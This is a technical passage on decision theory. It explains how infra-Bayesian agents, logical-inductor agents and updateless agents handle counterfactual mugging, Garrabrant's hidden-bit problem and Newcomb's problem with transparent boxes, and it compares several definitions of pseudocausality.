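An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of this money when it updates. Each element of its belief is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight, and b is an offset for the branches that did not happen. The pair gives a reward function f the value λE[f] + b, where E is the expectation under μ. In the simplest case, λ is 1 and b is 0 before the agent observes anything.

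When the agent makes an observation, it removes from each measure the branches that the observation rules out, which lowers λ. It adds the expected reward from those branches to the offset b. Finally, it subtracts the same constant from every offset and divides everything by another constant to return the values to a scale from 0 to 1.

In counterfactual mugging, let losing $100 have utility 0 and winning $10,000 have utility 1. Getting nothing then has utility 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Let Nirvana, the fictitious outcome of contradicting the prediction, also have utility 1. Murphy can choose a world in which Omega has predicted payment or one in which it has predicted refusal. The chance of heads is one half in both, so λ is 0.5 after heads. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if Omega predicted payment, and 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00495 if it predicted refusal.

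| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.00495 = 0.50495 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.0099 + 0.00495 = 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The agent pays, because it values paying at 0.5 and refusing at 0.0099, the same values as before the toss. On this scale, they correspond to $4,950 and $0. The final rescaling subtracts 0.00495 and divides by 0.5, which changes the values to about 0.99 and 0.0099 but keeps their order.

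Now suppose the agent conditions each distribution on heads in the ordinary way and drops the offsets. Paying is worth 0 if Omega predicted payment and 1 if it predicted refusal. Refusing is worth 1 if Omega predicted payment and 0.0099 if it predicted refusal. The worst cases are 0 for paying and 0.0099 for refusing, so the agent refuses and keeps its $100.

Here the agent pays because of the offset alone. In XOR blackmail, it also had to leave the probability masses unscaled, because the chance of a letter depended on the prediction. The chance of heads does not depend on the prediction, so an agent that scaled both masses back up to one would still pay as long as it kept the offsets.

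If Nirvana is worth 1 and the agent pays, the agent's expected payoff is 0.5 under a correct prediction and 0.50495 under a false one. Murphy minimizes this payoff, so Murphy only slightly prefers the correct prediction. A small change to the payoffs could make a false prediction better for Murphy, as in XOR blackmail.

### Agreement with the earlier self

Kosoy and Appel proved in 2020 that their update preserves the agent's original ranking in every such problem. In their Theorem 5, an agent with a hypothesis, a utility function and a policy has observed some history h and considers replacing its policy from h onwards. If the replacement is better, equal or worse under the agent's updated belief, then the whole policy with the replacement built in is also better, equal or worse, respectively, under its original belief. This property, called dynamic consistency, means that the agent gains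 nothing by binding itself before the coin lands.

The theorem relies on an update that needs more information than Bayes' rule, which requires only a prior and an observation. The infra-Bayesian update also requires the agent's utility function and its policy on the branches that did not occur, because the offset is an amount of utility that depends on what the agent would have done there.

In counterfactual mugging the agent has no choice to make on tails, so the second requirement is trivial. It matters in the coin-naming game that Diffractor and Vanessa used to motivate the update, where the right answer on heads depends on what the agent would say on tails. An agent that would say "tails" on tails should also say "tails" on heads, which guarantees 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the agent would mistakenly say "heads" on tails, the tails branch contributes nothing in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE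 HEADS. Saying "heads" on heads then guarantees 0.25, and saying "tails" guarantees nothing.

Kosoy and Appel concede that real agents do not know their entire policy on other branches, and they treat the requirement to know it as a theoretical gold standard.

A reader of their work asked why the earlier self should have any authority, since the agent that has seen the coin might be right to be indifferent and its past self wrong. Kosoy answered that the same objection applies to Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. It is still useful to know how an agent would behave if its past self could enforce its opinions. Regret guarantees are also defined relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with it. Kosoy allowed that the past self sometimes has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, as it might when the later self has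 had more time to compute.

### A bit that the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle for LIDT is a counterfactual mugging in which something the agent knows takes the place of the coin. Each day there is a new random bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the agent takes $5 or $10. The agent knows the bit. The predictor has a much more powerful logical inductor but learns the bit only much later. When the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 had the bit been 0. If this reward is $100, the two policies that matter compare as follows:

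| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The predictor that Garrabrant describes can foresee the agent's experiments, and it knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value for the bit. Even so, the LIDT agent learns to take $10 almost every day, because $10 is more than $5 and its choice never affects the reward. There is no reward when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if it had seen a 0.

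Garrabrant argues that the problem's structure is common, though the problem may seem contrived. Someone who wants to be able to keep secrets may need to act the same way when they have no secret, even if doing so is socially harmful to them. Poker players face this problem constantly. The example also shows that LIDT is unstable. An agent that does not yet know the bit would want to commit to taking $5 if the bit is 0, so it would prefer to rewrite itself to use a different decision theory.

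An infra-Bayesian agent that already has the right hypothesis treats the bit like the coin. When it sees a 0, the other branch adds an offset of $55 if the predictor expects it to take $5 on a 0, and $5 if the predictor expects it to take $10. The agent takes $5, because doing so is worth at least $2.50 + $55 = $57.50, while taking $10 guarantees only $5 + $5 = $10.

### No prior to return to

A Bayesian agent can solve Garrabrant's problem using updateless decision theory, which goes back to the prior the agent had before it learned the bit. According to *Embedded Agency*, this works when the prior already contains all the possibilities. Garrabrant did not know how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs do not have the required form.

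A Bayesian's current beliefs are its original beliefs conditioned on everything it has observed since. It can therefore still use the original beliefs, which include what it expects to follow from each possible observation. A logical inductor's prices on day 1,000 are not its day 1 prices conditioned on the theorems published in between, because traders have since won and lost money. The day 1 prices may be useless, and the later prices reflect more information but already settle the question. Once the deductive process has published that the bit is 0, the price of "the bit is 1" falls to about zero, so prices conditional on it become unreliable. Garrabrant mentions an earlier attempt to give logical inductors something like a prior, called universal inductors, but says that they do not work for this purpose.

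Demski's scheme of choosing a policy from early prices is a partial substitute. If the market on day f(n) still prices the bit for day n at about 50 cents, a policy chosen from those prices will take $5 when the bit is 0, provided the prices already reflect how the predictor behaves. The agent is then updateless only about what it learns between day f(n) and day n.

The lack of a prior is an even bigger problem when the coin is a computation. Suppose Omega looks at a distant digit of π instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before computing the digit, an agent that considers odd and even equally likely expects a policy of paying to earn $4,950 on average. After finding that the digit is odd, it knows that the digit could never have been even.

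According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the agent would pay anyway only if its designer gave it a fixed prior over mathematical statements and the agent followed that prior forever. It would then accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after calculating that 2 + 2 = 4.

Refusing also causes a problem when an AI has to write the program that will face Omega, and only the program will have enough computing power to find the digit. The AI expects $4,950 from a program that pays and nothing from one that refuses, so it should write one that pays. If the AI would itself refuse after computing the digit, it has a reason to build successors that reason differently.

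### Updatelessness and learning

Demski thinks an agent should not stay updateless about everything forever. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an Omega that returns every week with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays $100 every week indefinitely, because its prior still assigns probability one half to the other outcome. Demski expects many people who would pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and even more uneasy if Omega used a binary digit of π instead of a coin.

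The more serious complaint is that an updateless agent may fail to learn. Demski imagines a prior split equally between Earth and a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for policies that update on everything. With the usual payoffs, accepting the mugging has an expected value of $4,950 on Earth. If the lizards offer more than this for refusing, the agent refuses on Earth, however much evidence it has that it is there. A Lizard World with a probability of one in a million would have the same effect if the lizards offered more than about $5 billion. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives some weight to many strange worlds.

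Demski's alternative is an agent whose updates lag behind its evidence. At time t, it applies updateless decision theory to the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything observed by an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. It stops paying for an old coin once f(t) passes the toss. Demski wants such an agent to keep paying when Omega tosses a new coin each week, so f(t) must lag far enough behind t. It is an open problem whether an ordinary updateless agent can achieve the same with a suitable prior, one broad enough for it to learn that it faces counterfactual muggings.

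Demski also gives an imaginary critic's case against this. The critic argues that an updateless agent gives up the best action on its own branch only when its prior provides a good reason. Demski's agent eventually ignores that reason, so it has an incentive to make itself more updateless. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its decision theory unchanged, and that an agent with a broad prior is so ignorant at the start that it might well want to change.

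Demski also argues that a reason found in the prior is only as good as the prior. Suppose an AI's designers have narrowed the prior that humans would endorse down to two candidates, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one. The designers would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and update on the answer. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

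Garrabrant and Appel suggested treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain, so that a world like the lizards' could not have too much influence over the others. Counterfactual mugging is a hard case for this idea, because the agent in the branch where it pays gets nothing in return and would agree only as part of a larger deal. Demski gives a toy analysis in which the agent pays only some of the time, but calls it hand-wavy. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an index of work on such compromises, lists one later attempt, Demski's *Geometric UDT* of November 2025.

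A simpler compromise is to update on computations but not on observations. Agents that do this never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and they can still cooperate in familiar Newcomb-like problems. They lose money in muggings that use a digit of π, but a supporter of this rule expects such muggings to be rare. An agent that saw one coming could also commit itself in advance, for example by building another agent. One objection is that bargaining among several agents may often have the same structure as these muggings.

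### Computations as observations

The infra-Bayesian theory of 2020 does not by itself cover the digit of π. For such cases, Kosoy proposes Turing reinforcement learning, a 2019 scheme that connects the agent to a computer. The agent treats the output of any program it runs as an observation. The prior includes the knowledge that the computer's answers are consistent, but it need not include a system for proving theorems. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world as the output of a program without specifying that output. For example, one hypothesis might be that Omega asks for money whenever a certain program prints an odd digit.

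If the digit is an observation, the infra-Bayesian update treats it like a coin. An agent that favoured paying before it ran the program still favours paying afterwards, because the offset preserves the value of the answer that did not come up. It does not need to return to earlier market prices. In principle, this gives the agent the updatelessness about computations that LIDT lacks.

But the agent may not favour paying in the first place. That depends on what its hypothesis implies about the digit, as a calculation on the same scale as before shows:

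| Chance of an odd digit under the hypothesis | Paying guarantees | Refusing guarantees | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | Pay |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0099 | Pay |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | Refuse |

In the last row, Murphy makes the digit odd, and the agent loses $100 and gets nothing in return. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the computation therefore refuses to pay, even before it has run the program. It would pay only if it already had some idea of how often such digits are odd, perhaps from computing others.

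The fixed digit causes another problem. Suppose the agent would pay, and Murphy chooses a world in which the digit is certain to be even and Omega has predicted refusal. The agent gets nothing, and the odd digit that would let it refute the prediction never appears. A fair coin would give it a 50% chance of refuting the prediction. A hypothesis can exclude false predictions, but such a hypothesis is acausal. With false predictions excluded, the agent could use a hypothesis such as "at least 30 of every 100 digits are even", which can be true of a fixed sequence. Always paying would then guarantee an average of 0.3, compared with 0.0099 for always refusing.

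Kosoy's main aim was to let the agent decide which computations are worth running. Suppose the agent learns from a few observations that part of its environment follows a short program, but the program is too slow to use when the agent has to act. A much longer program computes the same function quickly, but learning it from the environment would take a huge number of observations. Instead, the agent can use its spare time to learn by computation that the two programs are equivalent, and then rely on the fast one. It can therefore use reasoning to prepare for situations it has not yet met, as Demski wanted.

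Kosoy thought it could be proved that the agent can exploit any combination of a mathematical regularity and a physical one, given enough computed examples to learn the first and enough observations to learn the second. In 2019 this was an unproved goal, and Kosoy called the proposal half-baked and had not worked out the details. The consistency theorem of 2020 applies once computed results appear as observations in a valid hypothesis, but it does not establish that an agent can learn such a hypothesis, or that it would learn to pay when the coin is a digit of π.

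Demski doubts that Turing reinforcement learning fully accounts for how beliefs change through thought. In this framework, an agent's beliefs about the physical world can change without any new physical observation, because the computer has supplied evidence. Kosoy thinks this is enough to explain why a rational agent may change its mind by thinking. Demski would prefer a general test of which changes are rational that does not depend on modelling the source of the extra evidence. The logical induction criterion is a test of this kind.

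Turing reinforcement learning also has Demski's problem of the old coin. Suppose Omega returns every week with the same digit of π, and the agent's original hypothesis favours always paying. By the consistency theorem, the agent keeps paying long after it has computed the digit. Kosoy's exception for a past self that trusts later reasoning does not help, because an agent that treats computed results as observations applies the standard update to them too.

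## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In counterfactual mugging, the coin flip gives the agent a 50% chance of reaching the situation where its action would refute a false prediction. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, a false prediction can prevent the agent from ever reaching such a situation, and the infra-Bayesian method can then fail.

The second box still holds $1,000 and the first holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, but the agent now sees whether the first box is full before it chooses. Its policy must therefore include a choice for an empty first box and a choice for a full one, which makes four possible policies. Since the two choices may differ, the problem must also specify which one Omega tries to predict.

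A causal agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because that always adds $1,000. An evidential agent does the same if Omega occasionally errs, since its choice is no evidence about contents it can already see. (If Omega never errs, taking both boxes when the first is full may have probability zero, and the evidential agent's expectation is then undefined.) Omega foresees this, so both agents usually leave with $1,000. Making the boxes transparent therefore removes an advantage that defenders of evidential theory often cite, which is that its followers get rich in the original problem.

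### When the empty box decides

Suppose Omega leaves the first box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. An agent that would take only the first box on seeing it empty, even though it would then get nothing, always finds that box full and can take both. The best policy is therefore to take only the first box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full.

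Gelb's supra-POMDP finds this policy. Murphy chooses one of the four possible predictions, and any action that contradicts the prediction removes probability mass. On Gelb's scale, the loss is 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000.

| If the first box is empty | If it is full | Income if Omega is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
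| Take one | Take both | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,000 | 1 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | 1 |

Murphy can make the agent find an empty box only by predicting that it would then take both boxes. If the prediction is false, the agent refutes it by taking only the empty box. Murphy could also make the opposite mistake, by predicting that an agent would take only an empty box when it would actually take both. This agent would find a full box and never get the chance to refute the prediction. But the mistake would make the agent a million dollars richer, so Murphy would not choose to make it.

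### When the full box decides

In the more usual version, Omega fills the first box only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so always finds $1,000,000. One that would take both finds the first box empty, and then gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes or nothing if it takes only the empty one.

Suppose Omega is perfect, and let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. Gelb's model now gives the wrong answer:

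| If the first box is empty | If it is full | Modelled loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 1 | 0 |
| Take one | Take both | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.999 | 0 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The third policy earns $1,000,000 in the true problem but has a loss of 0.999 in the model. There, Murphy predicts that the agent always takes both boxes, so the first box is empty and the agent takes both, as predicted. The agent would contradict the prediction only if it saw a full box, which never happens, so no probability mass is missing. If the agent instead always takes one box, Murphy predicts that it would take one if the first is empty and both if it is full. The first box is then empty, and the agent takes only that box, as predicted, and gets nothing.

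The modelled loss is therefore lower if the agent would take both boxes when the first is empty, which is worth $1,000, but it does not depend on what the agent would do when the first is full, a choice worth $1,000,000. An agent that relies on this model might still happen to adopt the third policy, and a real Omega would then reward it every time. But it might equally well adopt the fourth and earn $1,000 per round forever, with no regret under the model. Making Nirvana infinitely good does not help, because the chance of reaching it is exactly zero.

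Parfit's hitchhiker is a better-known problem with the same structure. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take them to town only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller only loses by paying, but a traveller who would not pay never gets there. If Murphy falsely predicts that the traveller will refuse, the traveller dies in the desert with no chance to show that the prediction was wrong.

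Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory that can run as code in a learning agent. Functional decision theory chooses correctly in all of Gelb's examples. The infra-Bayesian version also does, at least in the limit of many episodes, except when Omega is a perfect predictor and fills the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full.

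### Pseudocausality

Kosoy and Appel defined pseudocausality in 2020 by comparing policies. Suppose Murphy can choose a certain probability distribution over histories against one policy, and a second policy acts the same way in every history with positive probability under that distribution. Pseudocausality requires that Murphy can also choose that distribution against the second policy. The policies differ only in situations that never arise under the distribution, so the difference must not affect what happens.

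The perfect full-box problem violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes is certain to find the first one empty and get $1,000. An agent that takes both boxes if the first is empty, but only the first if it is full, would act the same way in that history. The condition therefore requires that Murphy be able to give this second agent an empty box too, whereas in the true problem it always finds a full one. Allowing Murphy to do this would satisfy the condition but turn the problem into the faulty model above.

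Kosoy and Appel distinguish three classes of hypotheses:

- A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments that respond only to the agent's actions, though they may send it to Nirvana.
- A pseudocausal hypothesis is what remains of such a set after one deletes every outcome distribution with some chance of Nirvana.
- An acausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana either, but need not satisfy the pseudocausality condition.

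The original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal, which is why hard-coded environments with Nirvana can represent them.

Appel also gives an informal test, by which perfect predictors cause trouble only in problems where the agent must make a good situation worse in order to make it possible. If the prediction is about what the agent does when it sees a full box, for example, the agent must be willing to give up $1,000 in front of a full box. Similarly, the hitchhiker must be willing to pay in town. A false prediction keeps the agent out of the good situation, which is the only place where it could refute the prediction. In other problems, the agent must make a bad situation worse in order to prevent it. If the prediction is about what the agent does when it sees an empty box, the agent must be willing to give up $1,000 in front of an empty box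 so that the box won't be empty. A false prediction then puts the agent in front of an empty box, where it can refute the prediction.

Gelb uses a weaker definition, which takes the payoffs into account. A problem is pseudocausal in this sense if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy π that agrees with π* in all situations that arise under π is also optimal.

The perfect full-box problem has two optimal policies, "both if empty, one if full" and always taking one box, and neither has this property. Always taking both boxes is far from optimal, but it leads to an outcome that the first optimal policy could also have produced. The policy "one if empty, both if full" is also far from optimal, and it leads to an outcome that the second could have produced.

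The two definitions give different results for the version in which the box's contents depend on what the agent would do if it found the box empty. Under the policy "take one box if it is empty, both if it is full", the agent finds a full box and takes everything. An agent that always takes both boxes would act the same way in that history, but in the true problem it never finds a full box. The problem therefore fails the 2020 condition. It satisfies Gelb's because the only mistake that the agent could not refute is one that would benefit it.

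### Gelb's optimality theorem

Gelb's theorem is about an agent that faces the same Newcomb-like problem in endless episodes and multiplies the weight of each successive episode by a discount factor γ below 1. If the problem is pseudocausal in Gelb's sense, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the lowest loss in the true problem as γ approaches 1. The same holds for policies: if a family of policies, one for each γ, becomes optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit, it also becomes optimal for the true problem. (Whether an agent can learn that it is in this supra-POMDP is a separate question.)

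One half of the proof shows that a policy's modelled loss is never below its true loss, because Murphy can always predict correctly.

For the other half, suppose the agent follows the optimal policy π* in every episode. If a prediction never conflicts with what π* does, then π* could have produced every outcome of the predicted policy. By pseudocausality, the predicted policy is then also optimal, so the prediction does not harm the agent. Any harmful prediction therefore loses some probability mass. Because there are only finitely many predictions, the mass that survives a harmful one is at most some number a < 1.

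If Murphy makes m harmful predictions, at most a^m of the mass survives, and the average loss is at most a^m. Those m episodes also have a combined weight of at most 1 − γ^m in the average. When γ is close to 1, this weight is negligible unless m is large, in which case the surviving mass is negligible. Murphy's advantage from false predictions therefore vanishes as γ approaches 1.

This argument fails in the perfect full-box problem, because Murphy can repeat a harmful prediction in every episode without reducing the mass.

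### When Omega sometimes fills the wrong box

Suppose Omega always fills the first box when it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, but also fills it by mistake with probability ε when it expects the agent to take both. Taking only the full box is still the better policy as long as ε is below 0.999, since it earns $1,000,000, while always taking both earns $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000 on average. The problem is now pseudocausal under both definitions, because whenever a prediction is false, the agent has at least probability ε of seeing the full box and refuting it.

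With an infinite reward for Nirvana, one round is enough. Let ε be 1 per cent, and suppose Murphy predicts that the agent always takes both boxes when it would actually take only the full box if it saw one. The agent then has a 1 per cent chance of Nirvana, so its expected reward is infinite. Murphy avoids this by predicting correctly, which makes the agent's policy worth $1,000,000, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes. The agent would choose correctly even if ε were one in a billion.

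Because missing probability mass has no loss, one round is not enough to separate an agent that always takes both boxes from one that takes both only when the first box is empty. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. Murphy predicts "always both" for each agent. With probability 0.99 the first box is empty and the loss is 0.999. In the other 1 per cent of cases the first box is full. The agent that always takes both boxes then gets $1,001,000, with a loss of 0. The other agent contradicts the prediction, which results in missing mass and so also a loss of 0. Both policies therefore have a worst-case loss of 0.989.

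A Nirvana worth a finite sum N would break the tie once N exceeded $1,001,000. But Murphy would still predict falsely unless the false prediction gave the agent more than $1,000,000 on average. That average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01N, which exceeds $1,000,000 only if N is more than $99,901,000.

Appel makes the same point with the hitchhiker. Suppose the driver is right 99 per cent of the time, and that the traveller values surviving and keeping the money at 0.5, surviving and paying at 0.4, and dying at 0. If Nirvana is worth 100, paying guarantees 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing guarantees 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If Nirvana is worth only 1, Murphy predicts refusal for a traveller who would pay, and the guarantee for paying falls to 0.01. Paying still has the higher guarantee, but for the wrong reason, and Appel warns that small changes to the problem would make the agent choose wrongly.

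The two policies have different losses when the problem is repeated. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts Murphy's prediction, so its average loss stays at 0.989 regardless of the number of episodes. An agent that would take only one box if it saw that box full loses 1 per cent of the remaining mass each time Murphy falsely predicts "always both". Its worst average loss is 0.979 with two episodes, and Gelb shows that this converges to 0.001, the policy's true loss, as the number of episodes grows.

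Gelb states only the limit, but the model also allows a derivation of how many episodes this takes. Suppose Murphy makes k false predictions in n episodes. A share (1 − ε)^k of the mass survives them, and they contribute about k/n to the average loss, so Murphy obtains roughly

(1 − ε)^k × k/n.

If n is below 1/ε, Murphy does best to predict falsely every time. If n is larger, the best k is about 1/ε, because further false predictions destroy more than they add. The loss is then about 0.37/(εn), so it is small only if n is much larger than 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, the exact calculation, which includes the loss of 0.001 from correct predictions, gives these results:

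| Episodes | Murphy's best number of false predictions | Worst average loss if the agent takes only a full box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 |
| 100 | about 100 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | about 90 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

From about 99,000 episodes onwards, Murphy no longer gains from even one false prediction. A false prediction would spoil a single episode for the agent, but it would also reduce the small losses in all the others by 1 per cent.

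For an agent that discounts the future, 1/(1 − γ) replaces n. If Omega errs once in a million episodes, the agent must therefore care about many millions of episodes for the model to give reliably correct values for the agent's policies.

### Repairs for a perfect predictor

No amount of repetition helps if Omega never errs. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel considered several ways to handle this case.

One approach is to make the agent explore. The agent has an intended action for each situation, but an exploration coin occasionally makes it do the opposite. Omega predicts the agent's intentions and sees the coin. When the coin makes the agent explore, Omega reverses its usual decision about the first box, since it knows the agent will reverse its action. The agent goes to Nirvana if its intention differs from Omega's prediction.

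Suppose Omega wrongly believes that the agent always intends to take both boxes. On an exploration round, Omega expects the agent to take only the first box if it is full, so it fills that box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. This intention refutes Omega's prediction, even though the coin then makes the agent reach for both boxes. Every false prediction now has a chance of being refuted, so ordinary environments with Nirvana can represent the problem.

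However, exploration lowers the agent's income. Suppose the agent intends to take only the first box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, and explores in 1 per cent of rounds. In those rounds, Omega leaves the first box empty and the coin makes the agent take only that box, so it gets nothing. Its average income falls from $1,000,000 to $990,000. The agent also needs a reliable record of what it intended to do. If the reward for a contradiction is finite, the exploration rate takes the place of ε, so rarer exploration requires more episodes.

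Another approach treats a perfect Omega as the limit of increasingly reliable ones, but the obvious way of doing this fails. Suppose Murphy predicts "always both" for an agent that would take only a full box. With an infinite Nirvana, the agent's expected reward is infinite for every positive ε but drops to $1,000 at ε = 0. A closed set of environments must contain the ε = 0 limit, so Murphy can choose it.

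Kosoy and Appel avoid this with surmeasures. A surmeasure is an ordinary measure plus a label that marks each history ending in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A possible history can have measure zero, in which case its mass is infinitesimal, written 0+. In the limit, the first box is then empty with probability 1, but there is still a 0+ chance that it is full and the agent refutes the prediction. Murphy avoids every option in which Nirvana is possible, which again excludes the false prediction.

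This requires a new distance, because under the usual one, measures whose chance of Nirvana shrinks to zero converge to a measure that rules Nirvana out. Kosoy and Appel add a term γ^t to the distance between two measures, where t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that only one of them allows. The limit then keeps the label that marks Nirvana as possible. They prove that completing the space of ordinary measures under this distance gives exactly the surmeasures.

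Surmeasures can represent a perfect Omega as something like a set of environments, without any real exploration. But these environments contain events of infinitesimal probability, which the agent could not detect from the frequencies it observes. Surmeasures also require an infinite reward for Nirvana. An infinitesimal chance of a finite reward adds nothing to the expected reward, so surmeasures cannot repair the missing-mass model.

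The simplest option is to drop environments and use the acausal belief function directly. It assigns a full box and $1,000,000 to both policies that take only that box when they see it full. It assigns $1,000 to always taking both boxes, and $0 to "one if empty, both if full". The agent therefore takes only the full box. Kosoy and Appel proved that one can translate any acausal hypothesis into a corresponding hypothesis with surmeasures and back without loss.

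The acausal form also handles updating in the hitchhiker problem. After arriving in town, a traveller who would pay keeps a mass of 0.99 on surviving and paying, while one who would refuse keeps only 0.01 on surviving with the money. Death has utility 0, so the lost branches add nothing to the offset, and the values are again 0.396 and 0.005. With a perfect driver they become 0.4 and 0, and the traveller still pays. As mentioned, though, a practical algorithm is harder to find for this form than for a supra-POMDP.

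### How the 2021 theory reorganises the classes

Appel later considered the 2020 treatment somewhat embarrassing because of its many technical conditions and hacks. In *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* (2021), Appel characterises the three classes by what a state of the world has to contain:

| Class | A state contains | How the agent affects what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | A policy and a complete history that it could produce | The history may depend on the policy itself |
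| Pseudocausal | A complete history only | The agent makes a history impossible by acting against it |
| Causal | A rule that gives an observation after every sequence of actions | The agent supplies the actions |

Each class can describe the world from outside, with the agent as one part of it, or from the agent's point of view, with its actions as an input. Either description can cover whole histories at once or go step by step. Appel proved that the translations between these four forms agree with one another in all three classes.

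Nirvana follows from one of these translations, so it is not a separate assumption. Suppose a hypothesis describes complete histories from outside. To work out what would happen if it followed a certain policy, the agent updates on the history being one that the policy could produce. This update turns the probability of all other histories into guaranteed utility at the maximum value of 1. Acting against the predicted history therefore counts as the best possible outcome, just as missing mass counts as zero loss in Gelb's model.

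A further theorem explains why the encoding failed in the full-box problem. If an agent only acts in a well-behaved infra-Bayesian decision process, the resulting hypothesis is always pseudocausal, apart from a possible change of scale, no matter how many hidden states are added. To get an acausal hypothesis, one must also update the initial state on the agent's whole policy before the first step. Converting an acausal hypothesis to a pseudocausal one means deleting the policy from the state, which allows Omega to be wrong.

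The new theory also measures how much harm this does. When the maximum reward is 1, a problem is pseudocausal if a false prediction is never worse for the agent than a correct one, whatever the agent's utility function. Appel weakens this to "x-pseudocausality", with x between 0 and 1. For hypotheses made up of ordinary probability distributions, the chance of refuting a false prediction must be at least x times the largest difference that the prediction makes to the probability of any event (the total variation distance). If all ordinary utilities lie between 0 and x, allowing false predictions does not change the value of any policy.

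This agrees with the earlier calculation for an unreliable Omega. A false prediction of "always both" changes the outcome completely, so the distance is 1, and the agent can refute it with probability ε. The problem is therefore x-pseudocausal for x = ε. If ε is 1 per cent, ordinary outcomes must lie in the lowest hundredth of the utility scale, so Nirvana must be 100 times as good as the best of them, or $100.1 million. This is slightly more than the $99.9 million that this case required.

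Raising the value of Nirvana in this way lets the agent handle more problems, but it also makes the agent more inclined to choose an action merely because its hypothesis makes that action improbable. In the extreme case of an infinite Nirvana, the agent would always choose a policy that its hypothesis gives no chance of being right.

Whether a problem counts as pseudocausal thus depends on the definition:

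| Version | 2020 definition | 2021 definition, maximum reward 1 | Gelb's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box decides | No | No | Yes |
| Full box decides, Omega perfect | No | No | No |
| Full box decides, Omega errs with probability ε | Yes | Only for x up to ε | Yes |

The 2021 definition is the strictest about unreliable predictors because it applies to a single run with a finite reward. Gelb's definition also uses a finite reward, but its accompanying theorem allows any number of episodes.

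### Should the agent be expected to succeed?

Some readers took the failure with transparent boxes as a sign that Nirvana merely returns the answer one builds into it. Kosoy replied that the important question is what an agent can learn, and suggested making pseudocausality one condition for a fair decision problem.

Kosoy argues that a learning agent that observes something impossible under a hypothesis should discard that hypothesis and rely on others. This causes trouble when the boxes are transparent. If Omega is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one, so to work out what it should do with a full box, it has to plan for an observation that its own policy makes impossible. An updateless agent can do this, but Kosoy calls an agent that refuses to discard the hypothesis "too updateless", and would let the agent disagree with its earlier self in such cases to preserve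 learnability. Kosoy suspects that an impossibility theorem explains the conflict between updatelessness and learnability, but has not proved one. The critic who had raised the issue still expected a good learning agent to solve the problem.

Kosoy later qualified this view for infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses describe a physical world and the computations that run in it. Such an agent would take one box in a natural repeated version of the perfect full-box problem, but it can still differ from updateless decision theory in other problems. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the first box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent takes one box, but the physicalist agent may take both because it regards a version of itself that pressed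 the unintended button as "not really me", and therefore as unpredictable.

### Logical inductors

No published analysis seems to cover transparent boxes for agents that use logical inductors. But LIDT's choice rule implies a good deal about the version in which the predictor fills the box based on what the agent would do on seeing it full. Suppose the agent plays every day, looks at the boxes before consulting its prices, counts only that day's money, and experiments at random.

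If Omega predicts only the agent's deliberate choices, the agent ends up earning $1,000 a day. At first it usually takes only the full box, but it earns $1,001,000 when it experiments with taking both, so it switches to taking both. Omega then leaves that box empty. Because the agent never sees it full again, it can't learn to switch back.

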